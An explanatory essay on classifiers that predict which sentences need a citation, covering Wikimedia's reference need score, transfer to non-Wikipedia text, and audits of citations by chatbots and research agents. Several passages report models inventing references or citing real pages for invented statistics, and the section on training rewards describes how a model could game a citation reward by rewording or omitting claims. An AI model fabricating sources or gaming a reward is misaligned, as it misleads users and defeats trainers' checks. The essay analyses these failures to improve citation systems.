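In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds that a sentence needs a source by 0.743/0.391, or about 1.9. Odds of 85 to 15 become about 11 to 1, and odds of 10 to 90 become about 1 to 5.

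The right threshold depends on the text and the user. An editor with an hour to spare wants a short list of likely gaps, while someone checking an article before publication may prefer a long list that misses few of them.

### The reference need score

Wikimedia doesn't mainly use its classifier to flag single sentences. It combines the results for a whole article into a reference need score, the share of source-needing sentences that have no source:

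score = flagged uncited sentences / (cited sentences + flagged uncited sentences)

Suppose an article has 40 sentences with a citation and 60 without, and the classifier flags 20 of the 60. The score is 20/(40 + 20), or 0.33. A higher score means that a larger share of the needed sources is missing. Baigutanova and colleagues don't run the classifier on the 40 cited sentences because they assume that an editor who added a source was right to do so. Skipping these sentences also saves time.

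For an earlier version of the score, described in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) ran a classifier based on the 2019 network over every sentence and counted only those it flagged. If it flagged 30 of the 40 cited sentences in the example, as well as the 20 uncited ones, the score would be 20/(30 + 20), or 0.40. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same article.

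With this earlier version, they followed 20,000 randomly chosen English articles and the 10,000 most viewed ones from 2010 to 2020. In both groups, the average score improved, falling by about 20 percentage points. By the end, more than 60 percent of the sentences classified as needing a source had one. The most viewed articles scored better throughout, and their odds of improving were 2.65 times those of the random articles.

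The fall is probably real, because the same classifier scored every year, so its mistakes should distort the level of the score more than the trend. Baigutanova and colleagues credit community efforts such as Citation Hunt and 1Lib1Ref, a campaign that asks librarians to add one reference each, but they didn't test whether these efforts caused the fall.

Among edits that changed the quality of the references in the random articles, those by experienced editors lowered the score by 0.013 on average, and comparable edits by newcomers raised it by 0.016. Newcomers who had worked on an article on the same day as an experienced editor raised the score by about half as much as other newcomers did. They may have learned from the contact, but newcomers drawn to busy articles may also differ from the rest in ways that the matching missed.

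Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Articles on mathematics, physics and linguistics had high scores, which would normally mean that they are badly sourced. For mathematics and physics, Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that writers often support the text with a formula or a plot instead of a footnote. If so, the classifier flags sentences that people in these fields don't think need a footnote. An article full of irrelevant footnotes could also get a low score and so appear well sourced.

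The classifier's error rate causes a further weakness in the current version. In an English featured article with the average share of cited sentences, 57 percent, the score should be 0 if none of the other sentences needs a source. But the classifier flags about 39 percent of such sentences, or 17 in every 100 sentences of the article, so the score is 17/(57 + 17), or 0.23. In German featured articles, where only 23 percent of sentences have a citation, the same error rate would give 0.57. The actual rate may differ between languages, and some of the flagged sentences may need a source. Even so, a German article can look much worse than an English one just because its editors list their books at the end.

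The score's first users are businesses rather than editors. In August 2024, staff requested the classifier on behalf of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service for companies that reuse Wikipedia's content, according to *Request to host the Reference Need Model on LiftWing* on Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. Enterprise wanted to help customers judge the "safety" of each new version of an article. The first model went live that September and took about a second per article on average, but more than 13 seconds in a test on heavily viewed articles, which tend to be long. The distilled model that replaced it cut the average to 0.4 seconds.

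Wikimedia Enterprise now includes the score in its article data, along with a score for unreliable sources. Anyone can request the score for a given version of an article through a public interface. Baigutanova and colleagues hope the system will eventually help editors find missing sources, but leave testing it with editors to future work. A company that receives only the article's score can't see which sentences the classifier flagged, so it can't tell a neglected article from a carefully written one whose editors use few footnotes.

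## Whether a classifier trained on Wikipedia works on other kinds of text

A classifier can do well on Wikipedia partly by learning the site's customs, such as leaving lead sections without footnotes. Chatbot answers don't follow these customs. If the classifier has also learned more generally which claims readers want sourced, it should keep some of its accuracy on text not written for an encyclopedia.

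### Political debates

In 2019, Redi and colleagues ran the attention network they had trained on Wikipedia's featured articles on two collections of sentences from political debates on British and American television. In these collections, a positive label meant that a sentence contained facts for fact-checkers to verify. The network labelled most of the sentences as negative. Redi and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably find claims in such text, but they give no scores.

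They blame the difference in genre, which is plausible because debaters say "I" and "you", answer each other and make promises, while an encyclopedia has very few sentences like that.

The program flagged too few sentences, and the unfamiliar wording is a likelier cause than the difference in labels. Fact-checkers look for claims worth checking, while Wikipedia's editors look for claims that need a source. An editor would want a source for many statements that fact-checkers ignore, such as a candidate's claim to have been governor of Georgia for four years. A program that applied Wikipedia's standard well to a debate should therefore flag more sentences than the fact-checkers did.

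### Rumours on Twitter and political speeches

Wright and Augenstein (2020) used Wikipedia less directly. They first trained the language model BERT to decide whether sentences from featured articles needed a source. They then replaced its last layer, which makes that decision, and trained it again on tweets or speeches. This method shows whether training on Wikipedia first, called pretraining, helps with another task. Because they replaced the last layer, it can't show whether the original classifier would work on tweets or speeches without further training.

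The 5,802 tweets concerned five news events, and professional journalists had labelled 1,972 of them as rumours. Each program was trained on four events and tested on the fifth. The speeches contained 2,602 sentences, and fact-checking organizations had picked out those worth checking. For these, the program had to rank the sentences of a speech that was not in its training data.

The score for ranking is mean average precision. For each check-worthy sentence in a speech's ranked list, one calculates what share of the sentences up to and including it are check-worthy, then averages these shares. If a speech has two such sentences and the program ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all the speeches.

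In the table, "weights" means positive-unlabelled learning, which treats unmarked sentences as unknown rather than negative. Each score is an average of 15 runs, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Rumours (F1) | Speeches (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Target text only | 65.0 | 33.0 |
| Wikipedia first | 65.1 | 34.4 |
| Wikipedia first, with weights | 66.0 | 33.2 |
| Target text only, with weights | 66.6 | 18.8 |
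| Wikipedia first, with weights for both | 67.2 | 16.8 |

Ordinary pretraining on Wikipedia raised the score on rumours by only 0.1 points, while pretraining with weights raised it by a full point. Using weights on the tweets without any Wikipedia training raised it more than that, and adding Wikipedia training then raised it by another 0.6 points. Each average covers 15 runs, so these gains are probably not just due to lucky starting points, but they are small and based on five news events.

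Wright and Augenstein conclude that finding missing citations and finding rumours are similar tasks. Some of their examples fit this conclusion. One is a tweet repeating a report that 148 people were aboard an airliner that had crashed in the French Alps. Only 2 of 15 runs without pretraining classified it as a rumour, compared with 10 of 15 with Wikipedia pretraining and relabelling of the clearest cases. Wikipedia's editors also tend to add citations to second-hand reports that contain numbers. But a few chosen examples and a gain of about a point are weak evidence for treating the two tasks as one.

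Ordinary pretraining gave the best average score on speeches, 34.4 against 33.0. The pretrained runs had a standard deviation of 2.7, so the difference may well be due to chance. Weighting the speeches themselves cut the score by more than 40 percent, though the same step had helped with tweets.

To find out why, Wright and Augenstein had their two experts relabel the 100 top-ranked tweets and the 100 top-ranked speech sentences, again marking every checkable assertion. On tweets, the experts' labels matched the original ones about as well as they had on Wikipedia, with an average F1 of 84. On speeches, the average F1 was only 48. The experts marked about 95 percent of the speech sentences the fact-checkers had chosen, but they also marked many others, so the fact-checkers' choices made up only about a third of the sentences they marked.

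In one speech, the fact-checkers chose a sentence saying that new unemployment claims were near their lowest level in almost half a century, but not one saying that the unemployment rate was the lowest in many decades. A program has no basis in the wording for labeling the two differently.

Wright and Augenstein take this as evidence that the labels for speeches are much more subjective. I doubt the relabelling quite shows that, because the two groups answered different questions. The experts judged whether a claim could be checked, while the fact-checkers judged whether it was worth their time, and an organization that has checked one claim about unemployment can sensibly skip the next. To measure subjectivity, several people would have to answer the same question about the same sentences.

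The difference also helps explain why the weights did so much harm. They are based on the assumption that unmarked sentences may have been missed by mistake, but the fact-checkers probably left most of theirs unmarked on purpose.

### Scientific papers

Scientific papers are closer to an encyclopedia than debates are, since they are mostly factual prose with references. In *CiteWorth*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) built a dataset of about 1.18 million sentences from scientific papers, taken evenly from ten fields. They labelled the 32 percent of sentences that had a citation as positive.

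Removing a citation can leave a gap, as in "The work of has shown this", that a program can use to detect that a name is missing. The researchers therefore kept only paragraphs in which every citation came at the end of a sentence, in brackets or parentheses, and searched for leftovers such as a final "see" or "by". In a check of 1,000 sentences, 98 percent had no remaining sign of a citation, compared with 93 percent under a simpler method. Because of the restriction on citation position, the dataset has no sentences that name the cited author as part of their grammar, which are common in scientific writing.

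The best program used Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs, and processed a whole paragraph at once. Its F1 was 67.45, compared with 62.14 when it received one sentence at a time. Most of this gain of 5.31 points came from recall, which rose from 68 to 77 percent, while precision rose from 57 to 60. For comparison, flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 48. (These scores can't be set beside those for Wikipedia, where the tests usually had equal numbers of each label.)

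As on Wikipedia, some of the gain may come from learning where writers tend to put references. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence says that the authors had described a technique in earlier work, but the citation comes later, in the last sentence of the paragraph. A classifier that sees the whole paragraph is more likely to predict correctly that the earlier sentence has no citation. A reader who wanted to look up the technique would need the reference wherever it appeared.

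Wright and Augenstein also trained the program on one field and tested it on another, for five of the ten fields:

| Tested on | F1 when trained on the same field | F1 when trained on one of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69.1 | 66.7 to 68.3 |
| Chemistry | 67.6 | 65.1 to 66.6 |
| Psychology | 65.1 | 62.4 to 64.5 |
| Computer science | 62.0 | 56.7 to 60.1 |
| Engineering | 60.3 | 58.0 to 59.4 |

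The classifier always did best when it was trained on the same field it was tested on. When the fields differed, it did better if their language was similar. In most fields, even the worst choice of training field lowered the score by less than three points. Computer science was the exception, where training on psychology or chemistry lowered the score by about five points.

The scores depend more on which field the classifier is tested on than on which field it was trained on. Wright and Augenstein take this as a sign of stark differences in how the fields use citations. They may be right, but F1 also tends to rise with the share of positive sentences, and they report that share only for the dataset as a whole. If biologists cite more often, biology would score higher even if its citations were no easier to predict.

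None of these programs was trained on Wikipedia, so CiteWorth doesn't show how well Wikimedia's classifier would work on a scientific paper. There is good reason to expect it to do poorly, because researchers and encyclopedia editors cite for different purposes. Redi and colleagues point out that scholars cite to support original research, while Wikipedia editors cite to verify existing knowledge. Wright and Augenstein mention that researchers cite to credit existing ideas as well as to provide evidence.

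A sentence such as "The enzyme stopped working above 60 degrees" needs no citation in the paper that reports the experiment, because the evidence is in the paper's own tables. On Wikipedia, the same sentence needs a footnote, most naturally to that paper. Conversely, researchers who use a famous statistical method often cite its inventor to give credit, although no reader doubts that the method exists.

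A classifier trained on Wikipedia would probably flag many of a paper's own results as needing a source. It would also miss some sentences where authors cite other work out of courtesy or custom. Whether these count as errors depends on what the user wants the classifier to do.

### Other languages

Even within Wikipedia, a classifier can lose much of its accuracy when it is used on another language's edition. Quaremba and colleagues trained models only on English sentences and tested them in ten other languages, including Ukrainian, Indonesian and Albanian. In each language, they tested the models separately on translations of the English test sentences and on sentences from that language's own Wikipedia.

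The small language models were up to 87 percent accurate on sentences translated into Ukrainian, but 15 to 20 points less accurate on sentences originally written in Ukrainian. The language itself is unlikely to account for most of the drop, since the models handled the translated sentences almost as well as English ones.

A further comparison makes this clearer. The researchers also trained models on 5,000 sentences from each language's own edition. The figures below are for the version of Llama 3 that they adapted to work as a classifier, except that the 87 percent is the best result for any of their small models:

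| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences | English sentences | 90% |
| English sentences | The same sentences in translation | Up to 87% |
| English sentences | Native sentences, average of ten languages | 65% |
| Native sentences | Native sentences, average of ten languages | 67% |

The native sentences are harder to classify, whatever the model has trained on. Training on them improved performance by less than two points on average. It should have made up most of the drop if the English-trained model had failed mainly because it didn't know the languages.

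Wikipedia's language editions emphasise different subjects, so a test translated from English contains different claims from one drawn from another edition. The two labels are also unusually easy to tell apart in the English data, and they remain so in translation.

Another is that citation customs differ between language editions. The labels on translated sentences come from English editors, while those on native sentences come from each edition's own editors. For the smaller editions, Quaremba and colleagues also had to add "good" articles, which rank below "featured" ones, so more sentences may be missing a citation by accident.

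A classifier can learn some of the local custom. Training on native sentences beat training on English ones in seven of the ten languages, by about seven points in Ukrainian and Armenian. In Bulgarian it did about 11 points worse, but its results varied a lot between runs, so the training may have gone badly. Giving the English-trained model another 500 native sentences raised its accuracy by two to three points on average.

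For a small Wikipedia edition, using a classifier trained on English is still reasonable. Without any training examples in the edition's own language, it was more accurate on average than either of the prompted 2025 models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the experiment weakens the idea that classifiers learn a general sense of which claims need citations, because they lose most of their advantage over guessing when both the subjects and the editors change, even though the site and its basic policy stay the same. Quaremba and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside Wikipedia.

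### Text written by a language model

A limited search of research papers found no test of a citation-need classifier on text written by a language model, so it is unclear whether such a classifier works on a chatbot's answers.

The experiment by Ando and Harada comes fairly close, but its language models judged sentences from Wikipedia instead of writing their own. Ando and Harada gave 11 models the same pairs of sentences that they had shown to people and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. Ten of the 11 chose sentences with a "citation needed" tag more often than people did. The largest gap was for a version of Llama, which chose them 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for people.

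Ando and Harada suspect that the models learned Wikipedia's tagging habits from their training data, although they didn't test this directly. If so, a classifier trained on the same habits may share the bias. Even if it were as accurate on chatbot text as on Wikipedia, it could still flag claims that matter more to Wikipedia's editors than to the chatbot's users.

Judging by how the classifiers work, several features of chatbot text would probably cause errors, including its layout. Most short answers have no section titles for Wikimedia's classifier to use. They often contain one-sentence paragraphs and bulleted lists, and for each item the classifier would receive blanks in place of the neighbouring sentences. On Wikipedia, a sentence followed by a blank often has a footnote, so the classifier may flag list items too readily.

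The opening of a language model's answer often summarizes what follows, like the lead of a Wikipedia article, but the text after it has no footnotes. A classifier that has learned not to flag unsourced claims in leads could also miss them in the opening of an answer, if it recognizes the opening as a lead.

Chatbots also write many kinds of sentences that rarely appear in featured articles, such as greetings, advice, offers of further help and remarks about the user's plans. If the classifier behaves as the 2019 network did on debates, it will leave most of them unflagged. That would be right for "Happy to help!" but wrong for "You can safely take these two medicines together", which is an important medical claim phrased as friendly advice.

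Meaning can also depend on the user's question. A reply such as "Yes, in 1987" makes a claim only in combination with the question, which is missing from the input of a classifier that uses only neighbouring sentences in the answer as context.

The share of sentences that need a source also varies between a language model's answers, so a threshold chosen on Wikipedia would suit few of them. At the same threshold, most flags could be right in a biography while nearly all are wrong in a short story.

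Outside Wikipedia, the classifier probably works best on language model answers that read like encyclopedia articles, such as several paragraphs on the history of a city. Language models are trained on Wikipedia and can imitate its style closely.

Testing this would not be hard, but people would have to label many kinds of answers using a written rule. A chatbot's own links could not serve as labels, because they don't record anyone's judgment.

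## Choosing which sentences of a model's answer need a citation

A chatbot that links to sources has to decide where the links go. It can cite as it writes, or finish the answer and look for sources afterwards.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A system that cites while writing first searches for pages, numbers them and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer word by word, and at the end of a sentence it can produce a page's number just as it produces a word. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, call this a local decision because it depends only on the retrieved pages and the text so far. A single prediction determines both whether to cite and which page. If a sentence has no number, a reader can't tell whether it needed no source or the model failed to cite one it needed.

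A system that adds citations afterwards uses a second step to match sentences in the finished draft to pages. *C²-Cite* (2026) also describes methods that trace a sentence to its sources using signals inside the model, such as attention.

The simplest version of this second step adds a citation to every sentence, whether or not it needs one. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then cited the best match among 100 retrieved passages for each sentence. This method would add a citation even to "I'm happy to help", which makes no factual claim. A program could instead cite only good matches, but a poor match can mean either that the sentence needs no source or that it needs one and the search failed. A citation-need classifier could help tell these cases apart.

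Citing while writing and citing afterwards have each done better in different tests. On one set of factual questions, Gao and colleagues found that citations fully supported 74 percent of the 2023 ChatGPT's sentences when it wrote from retrieved passages, but only 27 percent when the citations were added afterwards. Saxena and colleagues got the opposite result with a small Llama model on questions from the same benchmark. Their best method for citing afterwards included 75 percent of the correct sources, compared with 37 percent for citing while writing. That method searched repeatedly and checked its citations, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither comparison shows which approach is better at leaving out citations that aren't needed.

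### How a metric punishes a sensible omission

The benchmark that Gao and colleagues built, ALCE, scores citations with two measures that later researchers have widely adopted.

Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning that it can't support the sentence alone and removing it doesn't weaken the support from the other citations.

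Suppose someone asks a chatbot what lichens are and how common they are. Two versions of the answer use the same five sentences but cite different ones, and each cited page supports its sentence:

| Sentence | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Good question! | – | – |
| A lichen is a fungus living with an alga or a cyanobacterium. | Cited | Cited |
| Lichens cover about 8 percent of the Earth's land surface. | Cited | – |
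| That is roughly one part in twelve. | – | Cited |
| Would you like to know how they reproduce? | – | – |

Version A is clearly better because it gives a source for the statistic but not for the arithmetic, which any reader can check. But both versions have a precision of 2/2 and an ALCE recall of 2/5. A loses recall for three sensible omissions, and B loses no more for omitting the one source a reader would want.

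Gao and colleagues knew that some sentences need no citation, but observed that almost all the sentences in their models' answers needed one. Treating every sentence as needing a citation is reasonable for short replies to factual questions, but works less well for a chatbot that greets people, does arithmetic and asks what they want next.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had annotators remove statements that were not worth verifying, then judge whether the citations supported the rest. The annotators removed very few statements, because the researchers counted every statement about the outside world as worth verifying, even "The Pope is Catholic". The main exceptions were questions to the user and statements by the system about itself. The researchers argued that a system can get obvious things wrong, and that what is obvious to one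 reader may not be to another.

This rule is much closer to checkability than to citation need. It removes the greeting and the closing question from the lichen answer but keeps the arithmetic, so it still can't separate the two versions:

| Sentences that count | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| All five (ALCE) | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Statements about the world (Liu and colleagues) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
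| Only the definition and the statistic | 2/2 | 1/2 |

The scores from both studies are now out of date. Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

### Claims without a source

Recent audits cover research agents as well as search chatbots. A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Language models do most of the judging in these audits, and several of the audits discard some sentences before counting.

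That first cut can change the result a great deal. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine chatbots and research agents in August 2025. A language model split each answer into statements and kept those it considered relevant to the question, which was meant to remove things like "That's a great question!" It then checked each remaining statement against every source that the system had listed, whether or not the statement cited it. The results for the five research agents were:

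| Agent | Statements per answer | Relevant | Relevant statements with no support | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Perplexity's very poor figure rests on about seven statements per answer, because the filter dropped the other 23. Perplexity also averaged 0.2 citations per statement, or about six per answer, and more than half of those were accurate. Hardly any of the relevant statements had support, so most of the accurate citations must belong to statements that the filter removed, which means it removed more than pleasantries. The model also judged support imperfectly, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with people's on 100 cases. I trust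 the finding that the agents differ widely more than any single percentage.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scored cited and uncited statements separately in *ReportBench*. For each of 100 published survey papers, they wrote a prompt that the paper would answer, then collected reports from research agents and other models in July 2025. A language model checked each cited statement against the cited page. The researchers removed uncited statements that were common knowledge, then had two Gemini models search the web and vote on whether each of the remaining ones was true.

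| Agent | Cited statements per report | Match their source | Uncited statements per report | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.9% | 38.9 | 95.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.9% | 49.6 | 92.2% |

About three in ten of the statements from OpenAI's agent had no citation, and nearly all of those were true according to the vote, so a missing citation was a poor sign of a false claim in these reports. This doesn't mean that uncited statements are more reliable than cited ones. The percentage for cited statements measures whether the cited page supports them, and a statement can be true even if its page doesn't support it.

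The newest audit of this kind comes closest to measuring which sentences need a citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source research agents on 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of research questions used in several audits. They asked GPT-5 mini whether each sentence of a report needed a citation and, if so, whether its citations supported it. Recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that had supporting ones, was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit.

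The low scores had different causes. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often cited a real page for a statistic it had invented. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open. AI-Q, a system of several models, lost citations when one model rewrote another's notes. In one case, a note cited Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to shareholders for his plan to keep most of his major holdings, but the final report repeated the point without the citation. The model that wrote the report had the source in its input, so it could have kept the citation without another search.

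Hirsch and colleagues also added one sentence to AI-Q's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." On 50 tasks, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent. Each figure has a standard error of more than three points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

Models' citations now usually link to a working page on the right topic, but the page supports the cited claim much less often. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions and checked every citation. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the pages were relevant. The pages supported between 39 percent of cited claims, for GPT-5 Mini, and 77 percent, for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures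 describe early 2026 at best.

Two of the study's rules affect these numbers. First, a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it. People often cite this way, but under this rule an uncited claim can also count as a cited one with poor support. Second, the judge of relevance saw only 5,000 characters of each page. If the judge of support had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down a long page.

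Specialised agents also cite real sources that are wrong for the claim or off-topic. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,863 citations by agents working on biomedical questions. Of those that led to a real record, 15.9 percent were to the wrong paper for the claim. *BizSage* (2026) tests business research agents and was written by the developers of one of them. About 40 percent of the valid citations from a competitor, InternAgent-1.5, were to sources in unrelated fields.

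### Invented references

Early chatbots often made up sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references in short literature reviews and found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's and 18 percent of GPT-4's did not exist.

Fabrication rates are usually lower for systems that search. In *OpenBioRQ*, about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers (0.7 percent) were fake. Most agents almost never invented one, but about 15 percent of GLM-5.1's identifiers did not exist. Many of these were clinical trial numbers that the model had produced from memory.

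Models do worse with web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten chatbots and research agents, mostly models from 2025. Their summary gives 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to about 23,000. They classed a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page. The share of invented links ranged from 3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent. The test would also count a dead link to a real page as invented if the archive had never saved that page.

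Programs can fix much of this without understanding the text. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to test their own links and had them replace the bad ones, the share it confirmed as broken fell below 1 percent for each model. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave an agent 104 vague references, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search alone, the agent got 28 percent completely right and corrupted details in 7 percent, for example by changing an unfamiliar author's name to a more common one. When software copied the entries from a bibliographic database, 83 percent were completely right and none had corrupted details. But the agent still picked the wrong paper about one time in six, nearly as often as before.

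*MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit which estimated that preprints and journal articles from 2025 contain about 146,000 invented citations.

A citation-need classifier could help with claims that have no source, but it can't catch invented or irrelevant sources. Developers could use it after the model writes an answer, while the model is writing, when choosing training data, and as part of the training reward. A limited search found no test of any of these uses with a classifier trained on Wikipedia editors' decisions, so all four are proposals. The results below come from the closest existing systems.

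### Flagging sentences after writing

The program splits a finished answer into sentences and sets aside those that already have a link. It runs the classifier on each remaining sentence, with the neighbouring sentences as context, and flags the sentence if its score is above a threshold. It then searches for a source for each flagged sentence. If it finds none, the model can hedge the claim or remove it.

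Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot about the royal palace in Madrid. The table shows a possible answer with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.5:

| Sentence | Link | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The royal palace is well worth a morning. | No | 0.12 | Not flagged |
| It has more than 3,000 rooms. | Yes | – | Not examined |
| Charles III commissioned Anton Raphael Mengs to paint one of its ceilings. | No | 0.81 | Flagged |
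| It stands in Madrid, the capital of Spain. | No | 0.56 | Flagged |
| You can walk in without a ticket after four o'clock. | No | 0.31 | Not flagged |

Flagging the Mengs sentence is useful because a search should find a museum or history page for the program to link to, but flagging the Madrid sentence wastes a search and adds a link that nobody needs.

The sentence about tickets matters most to the tourist, but the program doesn't flag it because it is worded as advice. The program also never opens the link for the 3,000 rooms, and that link could lead to a page about another palace.

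*SAFE* (2025), which is unrelated to the fact-checking program of the same name, describes the closest system. It first picks out the sentences in a model's answer that should get no quotation, then matches the rest to quotations from the sources. Adding the first step improved accuracy for both matching methods on all three datasets tested. This is good evidence that it can help to decide separately whether a sentence needs a citation. But the step is meant to prevent unnecessary citations, while a flagging tool also has to find claims that need a source and have none.

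Hirsch and colleagues used another closely related filter, a language model prompted to judge directly whether a sentence needs a citation. They used it to grade reports rather than to repair them.

Even a perfect classifier would miss the more common fault in the *ReportBench* results, which is cited statements that don't match their source. The average report from OpenAI's agent had about 19 of these. It also had 39 uncited statements, all of which the classifier could flag, but only about 2 of them were wrong according to the vote. Developers who want fewer misleading citations would probably gain more from a program that opens each link and checks the statement against the source.

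### Starting a search during writing

Here the classifier runs each time the model drafts a sentence. If the classifier gives a high probability that the sentence needs a citation, the system pauses, looks up the claim, and has the model rewrite the sentence from what it finds, with a citation. Unlike flagging sentences afterwards, this can correct a mistake before the model bases later sentences on it.

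Gao and colleagues built a similar system in 2023, but let the model decide when to search. On the factual questions, citation recall was 58 percent, compared with 74 percent when the model had the passages from the start. A current model would surely search better. Onweller and colleagues also mention a newer model for academic writing that triggers citation searches as it writes, but they don't report how well it works.

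If Wikimedia's classifier were run on an unfinished answer, the most likely failure would be that it triggers far too many searches. The classifier takes the next sentence as an input, but that sentence hasn't been written yet, so the input would always be blank. The classifier might then flag too many sentences, because a blank normally marks the end of a Wikipedia paragraph, where footnotes are common.

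Extra searches can also make citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to draw on. A system that shows the model only the pages for the current sentence might avoid this.

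A subtler problem is that the model drafts the claim before searching, so it looks for a page that supports the claim. Such a page would be easy to find for a false claim that has spread widely.

### Filtering training data

A developer could run the classifier over a model's training documents, count the sentences in each that need a source but lack one, and drop the documents with too many. A model trained on well-sourced text might learn fewer rumours and cite sources better.

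Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, propose using the editors' decisions more directly. They list the "citation needed" dataset among those that developers could use to fine-tune language models and to test them. They also warn that many models have probably already been trained on such datasets, which would make their test scores unreliable.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest working filter, which selects true claims. The researchers had a model answer each question eight times, extracted the claims, and kept those supported by a copy of Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant claims, leaving a checklist of facts that the model could state correctly and that a good answer should include. They used the checklists to reward the model in later training, with good results, but this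 doesn't show what such a filter would do to pretraining text.

A filter based on citation need would probably throw away the wrong documents. Most sentences in a good textbook state facts that a Wikipedia editor would want a source for, but many textbooks have few footnotes. A novel has almost no such sentences, so the filter would keep it and drop the textbook, along with many German featured articles that have few footnotes. The filter could also let through a false sentence such as "Fiji's largest island is Kauai."

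A narrower filter, applied to the example answers that teach a model how to cite, seems more promising. Developers could keep the answers in which the sentences the classifier flags have a supporting link and most other sentences don't. The classifier's mistakes would then affect where the model puts citations more than which facts it learns.

### Rewarding a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The classifier could determine which sentences count towards the score:

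reward = flagged sentences with a supporting citation / all flagged sentences

If the classifier flags only the definition and the statistic in the lichen answer, version A gets a reward of 1 and version B gets 0.5. With ALCE's recall as the reward, both would get 0.4, and the model could raise its score by also citing the arithmetic or by dropping the greeting.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes an early system that rewards good citations. Its evaluation uses ALCE's measures, which count every sentence in an answer.

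Li and colleagues' work is relevant here, although they rewarded models for true claims, not for citations. They observe that rewarding precision alone tends to make models too cautious, because the safest way to avoid a false claim is to make few claims. So they also rewarded the model for covering the facts on its checklist. If an answer gets six of ten facts on a checklist right, contradicts one and leaves out three, its precision on the checklist is 6/7, or 0.86, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. An answer that states only two of the facts, both correctly, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2. On tests of long answers, models trained with both rewards, plus a third for the truth of all their claims, balanced accuracy and coverage better than models rewarded for accuracy alone.

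The citation reward has the same weakness. A model could raise its score by rewording claims so that the classifier no longer flags them, or by leaving out claims that are hard to source. For example, if a user asked what lichens are and how common they are, an answer that only defined them, with one good citation, would get the full reward of 1.

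## Hedging when no source is at hand

A model that finds no source for a claim can leave the claim out or hedge it. The choice should depend partly on how likely the claim is to be right, which a citation-need classifier doesn't estimate. Uncertainty depends on the writer, unlike citation need, which depends on the claim and its readers. If a lichenologist and a schoolchild write the same sentence about lichens, it needs a source in both cases, but perhaps only the lichenologist has good reason to be sure of it.

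If "sure" means that some measure of the model's confidence is high, there are four cases:

| | Needs no source | Needs a source |
|---|---|---|
| The model is sure | "Paris is the capital of France." State it plainly. | "Charles III commissioned Mengs to paint a ceiling in Madrid's royal palace." Cite a source. |
| The model is unsure | "You probably mean the royal palace in Madrid." Hedge. | "The computer scientist Adam Kalai was born on 3 July." Search, and withdraw the claim if nothing turns up. |

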